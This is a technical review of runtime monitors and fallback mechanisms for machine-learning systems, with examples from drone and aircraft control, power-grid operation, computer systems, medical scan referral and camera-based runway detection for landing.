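If the anomaly score triggers an alarm, the controller follows the rest of the fallback plan from the previous step. The system has already carried out the first action of that plan, so the remaining actions still lead to the recovery region. The plan predates the alarm, so the new, unreliable camera estimate does not affect it.

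Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated drone that has to cross an unsafe strip of ground. Their controller first keeps a landing place on the near side within reach. The drone slows down, and it crosses only after the controller has found a plan that reaches the far side. A comparison controller looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, and its drone crashed in the unsafe strip. The simulations used a perfect alarm, so they test the planning but not the monitor.

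With a larger tolerance for camera errors, the drone uses the fallback less often but must keep wider safety margins in normal flight.

### The guarantee and the taxiing test

The planning method guarantees safety as long as the alarm comes no later than the first camera error beyond the tolerance. Since no real monitor is perfect, the researchers set the alarm threshold from past failures, as described earlier, and combine the two guarantees:

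probability of a safe run ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D

Here δ is the chosen risk setting and N is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault. D is the total variation distance between the old and new faults, which is zero if nothing has changed. If δ is 5%, N is 19 and D is zero, at least 90% of runs should be safe.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The dynamics are known, and disturbances such as wind have known limits.
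- The sensors used by the fallback are always accurate.
- A recovery region exists, and the controller can find a route to it at the start.
- The calibration runs come from the same mix of conditions as later runs and use the same controller, with a supervisor that knows the true camera error.

The main test was the taxiing simulation described earlier, in which the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the runway's centre line. In 20 demonstration runs without a monitor, rain began after 20 seconds. The camera network's estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

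The monitor's fallback was to brake to a stop using only the measured speed. The alarm came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It was trained only on images from clear mornings, so a large reconstruction error indicated an unfamiliar image. This error is an anomaly score rather than a measure of predictive uncertainty, but the method works with any score.

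The monitor kept missed faults within the guaranteed limit, and with a total limit of 10%, the aircraft did not leave the runway in any run. The monitor did stop some runs that would not have failed. In almost all of these, the error in the camera estimate had exceeded the tolerance, so the alarm was not false in the strict sense, but the error was too small or too brief to take the aircraft off the runway.

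These results are strong because the fallback was simple and the other sensors were reliable. However, the safety condition covered only the distance from the centre line, so stopping counted as safe even if another aircraft might need the runway. The controller also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, which would be a serious limitation if a brief shower could end a taxi run.

### An exact solver for a power grid

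Some systems cannot stop or wait for a person. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) studies a neural controller that sets generators, batteries and voltage equipment in a local power grid. If the controller's uncertainty is high, a conventional solver takes over and calculates the cheapest settings within the grid's limits.

The uncertainty score comes from a deep ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout. Each network predicts a distribution of future rewards, which are higher when costs and limit violations are lower. The epistemic score is the average squared distance from each distribution to their average. If two distributions have the same shape but are centred on −16 and −20, their average is centred on −18 and each is 2 away from it, so the score is 4.

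To set the threshold, Zhang collected states in which the neural controller did much worse than a reference controller. A permitted miss rate of 20% puts the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores in those states. In simulations, the solver then took over in 61.5% of new episodes and removed 88.0% of the constraint-cost gap, the extra penalty for breaking the grid's limits. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, it took over in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of the gap.

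Giving the solver a random 61.5% of the episodes would remove at most 61.5% of the gap on average, so the uncertainty score accounts for at least 26 percentage points of the improvement. The stricter setting raises the solver's share of episodes by 14 percentage points but removes only 6 more points of the gap.

The score also identified harmful conditions better than four older detectors based on distance or density in feature space. Its rank correlation with the loss of reward was 0.61, while theirs were between −0.22 and −0.16. All of them recognised unfamiliar conditions about equally well, with AUROCs of 97% to 99%, so detecting an unfamiliar condition was not enough to predict whether the controller would handle it badly.

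If the fallback runs in most episodes, the system also loses much of the speed that makes a neural controller attractive. The solver optimises one time step at a time, so it can't save battery power for the evening. If an attacker falsifies the sensor data and the solver uses the same data as the controller, the solver will find the best settings for the wrong state of the grid.

### Three computer systems

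Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure*, tested uncertainty-triggered fallbacks on three tasks in computer systems. They found no uncertainty estimator or fallback that was best for all three:

| | Server design | Cluster management | Disk requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts | memory bandwidth a server will use | whether services will respond in time | whether a disk will respond slowly |
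| Time available | seconds to minutes | milliseconds | microseconds |
| Preferred estimator | Bayesian neural network | conformal prediction | distance from the training data |
| Fallback | designer rejects the configuration or runs a simulator | rule based on processor use | send the request to two disks and use the first reply |

The server task used 1.2 million measurements from Google's data centres. Six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6% to 8.5% on server types from the training data, but 56% to 94% on a new type called Amber. A Bayesian network had a slightly higher error on the familiar types, 8.7%, with an average uncertainty of 1.2 gigabytes per second. On Amber its error was 47.7%, but its average uncertainty rose to 15.6 gigabytes per second.

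When trained on only two server types, the Bayesian network had high uncertainty for just one of the three unseen types, Amber, where its error was 56.0% and its uncertainty was 15.0. Its errors on the other two were 12.8% and 11.8%, with uncertainties of 1.9 and 3.4. A designer could therefore use the model for some new servers and run a simulation for others, although three unseen types are too few to establish a general uncertainty threshold.

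In the cluster task, an existing model called Sinan allocated processors to the services of a social-network application. Sinan was trained on loads of up to 150 users, and the share of requests that missed their response-time target rose to 5% at 200 users and over 22% at 450. Gohil and colleagues combined conformal prediction with a simple scaling rule as the fallback, which reduced missed targets by 2% to 11% at similar processor use. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4% to 16% but would have required replacing Sinan. A more cautious rule had the fewest missed targets but used up to three times as many processors.

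In the disk task, a typical request takes only about 100 microseconds, but the Bayesian network took 238 microseconds per request and conformal prediction about 500. Measuring the distance from the training data took 7 microseconds. Sending uncertain requests to both disks reduced the 99.9th percentile of response time by 57% with Mahalanobis distance and by 56% with straight-line distance. The researchers prefer straight-line distance because it flagged only 5.22% of requests, compared with 17.25% for Mahalanobis distance, and so duplicates less work.

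The study also compares two ways of running a fallback. Suppose the model takes 20 milliseconds and the fallback takes 15. If the fallback starts only after a rejection, a rejected case takes 35 milliseconds. If both start together, every case takes 20 milliseconds, provided there is a spare processor, but the fallback runs even when it isn't needed. Gohil and colleagues recommend running the fallback in parallel when time is short and it needs little computation, and starting it only after a rejection when it needs a lot.

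### Referring cases to people

In an early medical example of people as the fallback, Leibig and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout in 2017 to find uncertain diagnoses in retinal photographs of people with diabetes. Referring between 0% and 20% of the decisions, depending on the network and dataset, was enough for the rest to exceed the 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased cases detected) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) that Britain's National Health Service recommended.

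A fixed uncertainty threshold doesn't account for how well the person reviewing referred cases would do. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of error on one scan and 10% on another, while a doctor's chances are 30% and 2%. A threshold of 15% refers only the first scan, which the doctor is more likely than the model to get wrong. Learning-to-defer methods instead estimate both error rates and refer a case when the person's expected error is lower by enough to justify the referral.

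CoDoC (Dvijotham et al., 2023) uses the model's confidence scores and clinicians' past decisions to learn when to defer to a clinician. On past breast-screening cases from Britain, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with the usual reading by two clinicians, without missing more cancers. Because the cases were historical, the study could not show how clinicians would behave with the system in use.

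The Swedish MASAI trial tested a related approach, using an AI system's cancer-risk score instead of uncertainty. Most mammograms were read by one radiologist each, and those with the highest scores by two. The first results, from 2023, covered about 80,000 women. The reading workload was 44% lower than with standard double reading, and radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.1. The radiologists could also see the system's findings, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from the allocation of cases.

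A deferral rule can become unreliable when conditions change, because it depends on past estimates of who makes fewer mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson et al., 2026) therefore uses epistemic uncertainty to switch between deferral rules. Its two methods also allow for limited staff and few examples of human decisions, and outperformed earlier methods in fraud detection tests.

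### Workload and hard cases

The number of people available to review cases limits how many a monitor can refer. If it rejects 1,080 of 10,000 scans a day and a doctor needs two minutes for each, the referrals take 36 hours, or four and a half eight-hour shifts. Two doctors can read only 480 scans in their shifts, so a hospital with no more than two has to raise the threshold or let cases wait.

A change in conditions can overload staff just when they are most needed. If a new scanner doubles the rejection rate, the workload rises to 72 hours a day. A hospital needs a plan for this in advance, such as postponing less urgent cases or returning to the old procedure.

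People who see only referred cases may also make more errors than their overall record suggests. Suppose a doctor is wrong on 4% of all scans but on 12% of the referred ones. Based on the overall rate, we would expect 43 errors on the 1,080 referrals, about half of the model's 90, but the doctor would actually make 130, so referral would make the results worse.

The unusual mix of cases may also change how doctors judge them. Doctors who rarely see an ordinary scan may lose their sense of what is normal. Since most referred outputs turn out to be correct, doctors who can see the model's answer may start to approve it automatically. Hospitals can reduce these risks by adding some ordinary cases to the queue and asking for the doctor's diagnosis before showing the model's. Adding 200 accepted scans to the 1,080 referrals would increase the workload by 19%, but it would let the hospital check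 whether doctors' accuracy on ordinary cases is changing.

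## A worked case of a camera that locates the runway during landing

A camera system that finds the runway can help a pilot land, and could eventually land the aircraft itself. Two teams have built monitors for such systems and tested them on the same public dataset, Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD). One team uses predictive uncertainty directly, and the other chains three monitors that don't. In Europe, either system would need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before flying on a certified aircraft.

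### What the European regulator asks for

In a September paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that developers need evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain. The evidence includes robustness tests and performance monitoring. The paper also suggests questions authorities can ask developers, such as where the limits of the domain lie and how data drift, loss of performance and unexpected behaviour will be detected after deployment.

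EASA is still preparing detailed rules. Its concept paper of March 2024, which it says is not yet definitive guidance, addresses the particular uncertainties of machine learning, among other challenges, and includes a camera-based landing aid among its examples. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a new version of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The new version extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where a human may be remote or absent.

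EASA sets objectives but does not specify the tools for meeting them, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Developers therefore have to choose their own monitors and justify the choice. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops camera systems for aircraft, has separate sections on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and on estimating and validating uncertainty. The two LARD studies divide the problem similarly.

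### Four corners with standard deviations

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that locates the aircraft in two steps. First, a network finds the runway's four corners in the image. Then a numerical fit finds the pose, the position and orientation from which a camera would see the corners in those places. The fit requires the true coordinates of the corners on the ground.

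For each corner, the network assigns probabilities to the cells of a coarse grid and takes the weighted average of their positions. If cells 10, 11 and 12 get probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, the predicted position is 11.2. Averaging makes the prediction finer than the grid. The network also outputs a standard deviation for each horizontal and vertical coordinate, so it is a mean-variance network.

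The version used for the monitoring tests had an average error of 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 for the same network with an ordinary output layer. Its typical standard deviation was about 1 pixel. All the networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. However, the researchers cropped every image around the runway, so these results depend on another component finding the runway first.

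The stated standard deviations were slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest that a safety-critical system might widen them by about 20%, which would calibrate them on the validation images. The loss formula printed in the paper may help explain why they were too small, because it gives the penalty on large standard deviations twice its proper weight. If the researchers trained with that formula, the true errors would tend to be 1.41 times the stated standard deviations. The measured factor is nearer 1.2, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula.

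Calibration could also be worse at a new airport. The researchers describe splitting the images randomly into training and validation sets. Dario and colleagues, who work with the same dataset, instead put different runways in each set, because images of one runway are so similar that a random split leaks information from one set to the other.

### Testing whether the corners fit together

A network can output a small standard deviation for a badly misplaced corner, especially in an unfamiliar image. Valentin and colleagues therefore add a test from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. With a fifth, it can check whether all the measurements agree.

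Runway corners allow the same kind of check. A pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Three corners supply six coordinates, which are usually just enough to determine it. The fourth corner supplies two more, so if the network misplaces one corner, there is usually no pose that fits all four. The test has four steps:

1. Fit the pose, giving less weight to coordinates with larger standard deviations.
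2. Calculate where the four corners would appear from that pose.
3. Divide each of the eight differences from the predicted coordinates by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the prediction if the sum exceeds a threshold.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the stated standard deviations, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution. It has two degrees of freedom, because the fit uses up six of the eight coordinates. The probability that the sum exceeds a value t is then:

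P(sum > t) = exp(−t / 2)

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 5.99. The test would reject a sum of 9, since only 1.1% of predictions with ordinary errors have a sum that large.

The paper's text is a better guide to implementing the method than its printed algorithm, which rejects a prediction when the chi-squared density exceeds a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest at a sum of zero, so this rule would reject the best fits and accept the worst.

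### Why the test needs calibrated standard deviations

The threshold of 5.99 gives 5% false alarms only if the stated standard deviations are correct. If the true errors are 1.2 times the stated ones, the sums are 1.44 times as large, and the false-alarm rate rises to exp(−5.99 / 2.88), or 12.5%. The effect is proportionally larger when the target is stricter:

| True errors relative to stated errors | False alarms, target 5% | False alarms, target 0.1% |
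|---|---|---|
| 0.83 times | 1.3% | 0.005% |
| equal | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 times | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 1.41 times | 22% | 3.2% |

At 30 images a second, the rise from 0.1% to 0.8% means a false alarm about every 4 seconds instead of every 33.

Standard deviations that are too large cause fewer false alarms but more missed faults. If they are 20% too large, a misplaced corner has to be 20% further from its true position to trigger the same alarm. Valentin and colleagues explain this correctly, but then say that slight underconfidence keeps the test more sensitive and causes more false alarms, which is backwards.

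A very large standard deviation can hide a fault. A coordinate that is 20 pixels off, with a predicted standard deviation of 20 pixels, adds at most about 1 to the sum. A monitor therefore also needs a limit on the standard deviations or on the resulting uncertainty of the pose.

### Faults that the corner test misses

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers simulated this fault on all the validation images, and the sums were clearly separated from the normal ones. The test can therefore detect a large fault at one end of the runway. But the researchers tried only this kind and size of fault and did not publish a detection rate, so it is unknown whether the test would detect a shift of 20 metres.

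The test can't detect errors that move all the corners in a consistent way. If every corner is 10 pixels too far to the left, a camera turned slightly to the right would see them in almost the same places. The fit then returns a wrong heading, and the leftover differences stay close to zero. More generally, the eight coordinates can be wrong in eight independent ways, and six of these look like a change of pose.

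Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it misses perfectly correlated errors. For example, a bent camera mount would shift all four corners together. A network that picked out a parallel runway of the same size could also pass the test while placing the aircraft hundreds of metres to one side.

### Three monitors in a chain

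Dario and colleagues study an earlier step of the landing task, in which a detector draws a box around the runway. Their monitors run in sequence:

1. The operational design domain (ODD) check compares the aircraft's measured position and attitude with the limits of a landing cone. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4 degrees to either side.
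2. The OOD check measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these falls outside the range that was usual in training.
3. The detector processes the remaining images. The feature monitor then compares its internal values with those from correct detections in training.

These monitors are related to predictive uncertainty, but none of them estimates how wrong an output may be. The feature monitor comes closest, since it resembles the distance-based scores. Dario and colleagues list ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and conformal prediction as a separate family of monitors but test none of them, so their experiment doesn't show how well an uncertainty score would have worked on these images.

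The detector's error rate of 20.2% reflects a strict standard, because the predicted and true boxes had to overlap by at least 70% instead of the usual 50%. In the table, the middle three columns are shares of all images, and the last column follows from them:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
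| ODD check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD check | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD check and feature monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The full chain catches more than twice as many errors as the feature monitor alone, but mostly because it rejects 40.8% of the images instead of 10.6%. An accepted image is almost equally likely to be wrong with either method. Errors made up 38% of the images the feature monitor rejected, 22% of those the ODD check rejected, and 21% of those the OOD check rejected, compared with 20% for images picked at random.

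This comparison understates the value of the ODD check, which is not meant to find errors. The system is not designed to work outside the landing cone, so it should not use detections made there even if they are correct. An aircraft on a normal approach would also be outside the cone less often than these test images are. Among images inside the cone, the other two monitors together caught 33% of the errors and rejected 24% of the correct outputs. The feature monitor alone caught 18% and rejected 7%.

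The OOD check rejected 19.1% of the test images. The paper gives 1% as an example of how much of each property's range to cut off. Cutting 1% for each of the four properties would flag at most 4% of images like the training ones, or 8% if the cut applies at both ends of the range. The actual rate may be higher because the training images came from only 22 runways, and the test images show 79 others.

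The detector probably drew no box in many of its errors. Each test image contains exactly one runway, and the detector found 78.1% of them. Of the boxes it drew, 86.9% were right. These figures imply that at least 10% of the images had no box. (The figures are slightly inconsistent, since missing 21.9% of the runways should make the error rate at least 21.9%, not 20.2%.) The feature monitor has nothing to check on these images. But a landing system can easily detect that it has received no runway position, so these errors are less dangerous than a box in the wrong place.

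### What changes when the images are corrupted

Dario and colleagues also added five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. The ODD check can't respond to them, because the recorded position and attitude stay the same. The table shows four of the 15 combinations, again as shares of all images:

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | OOD check: errors missed | OOD check: correct outputs rejected | Feature monitor: errors missed | Feature monitor: correct outputs rejected |
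|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 56.3% | 14.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

On the original images, the feature monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD check with less than half as many false alarms. On most of the corrupted sets, the OOD check caught far more errors, but in five of the 15 combinations it did so by rejecting every image. On images with weak or medium frosted blur, the OOD check was no better than the feature monitor, presumably because this kind of blur hardly changes the four image properties.

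With medium noise, the feature monitor raised the error rate among accepted images from 60% to 69%, because it rejected four times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the detector's internal values, so whatever disturbs the detector also disturbs the monitor. Missing boxes may be another reason. If noise often prevents the detector from producing a box, the feature monitor can reject only the images that still have one, and these are more likely to be correct.

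The researchers consider the OOD check's many rejections acceptable because such corruptions are rare. The case for rejecting foggy images is stronger, because their ODD requires clear daylight without fog or rain, so a monitor should reject these images even when the detector can handle them. The dataset has no weather records, so the ODD check could not test for fog, and the OOD check partly filled the gap. In service, a visibility measurement could test for fog directly. At an airport with frequent fog, however, pilots would often be without the system when visibility was worst.

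### Checks that should be independent of the network's uncertainty

The two studies suggest how to divide the work between the network's own uncertainty and other checks:

| Problem | Suitable check | Does it use the network's stated uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft outside the landing cone, or bad weather | Compare measured position, attitude and visibility with fixed limits | No |
| Degraded camera image | Measure image properties before the network runs | No |
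| One misplaced corner | Test whether the four corners fit together | Yes, to scale the differences |
| All corners shifted together | Compare the pose with another sensor | No |
| Runway visible but hard to locate precisely | Limit the stated standard deviations | Yes |

Checks on operating conditions and image quality should not use the network's uncertainty, because the network may be confident in the conditions these checks are meant to exclude. The OOD check learns its ranges from training images, so it needs testing on runways that do not appear in those images.

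The comparison with another sensor has to be independent because it is the only check in the table that can catch a consistent shift of all four corners. Suppose that on past landings the height errors had a standard deviation of 4 metres for the camera and 3 metres for an altimeter. If these errors are independent, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 5 metres. A camera estimate 30 metres above the altimeter's is then six standard deviations away, and the monitor should reject it, however small the network's stated uncertainty. The 4 metres must come from labelled landings and not from the network, because a fault that inflates the stated uncertainty could otherwise hide the disagreement. A height comparison can't reveal a sideways shift onto a parallel runway, so detecting one would require an independent measurement of lateral position.

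The corner test is only partly independent of the network, because it uses the known runway geometry but takes its scale from the network's predicted standard deviations. Engineers could limit this dependence by capping each standard deviation at a value measured on held-out images. The cap would cause more false alarms on images that really are difficult, but a misplaced corner could no longer pass the test just because the network predicted a large uncertainty.

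Neither study ran its monitors together with an aircraft's controls. Dario and colleagues used only synthetic images and judged each one separately, while Valentin and colleagues say that real-world images need further study. Before relying on either design, engineers would have to test it on complete approaches to runways that the network has not seen, with faults smaller than 184 metres and with errors that shift all the corners together.
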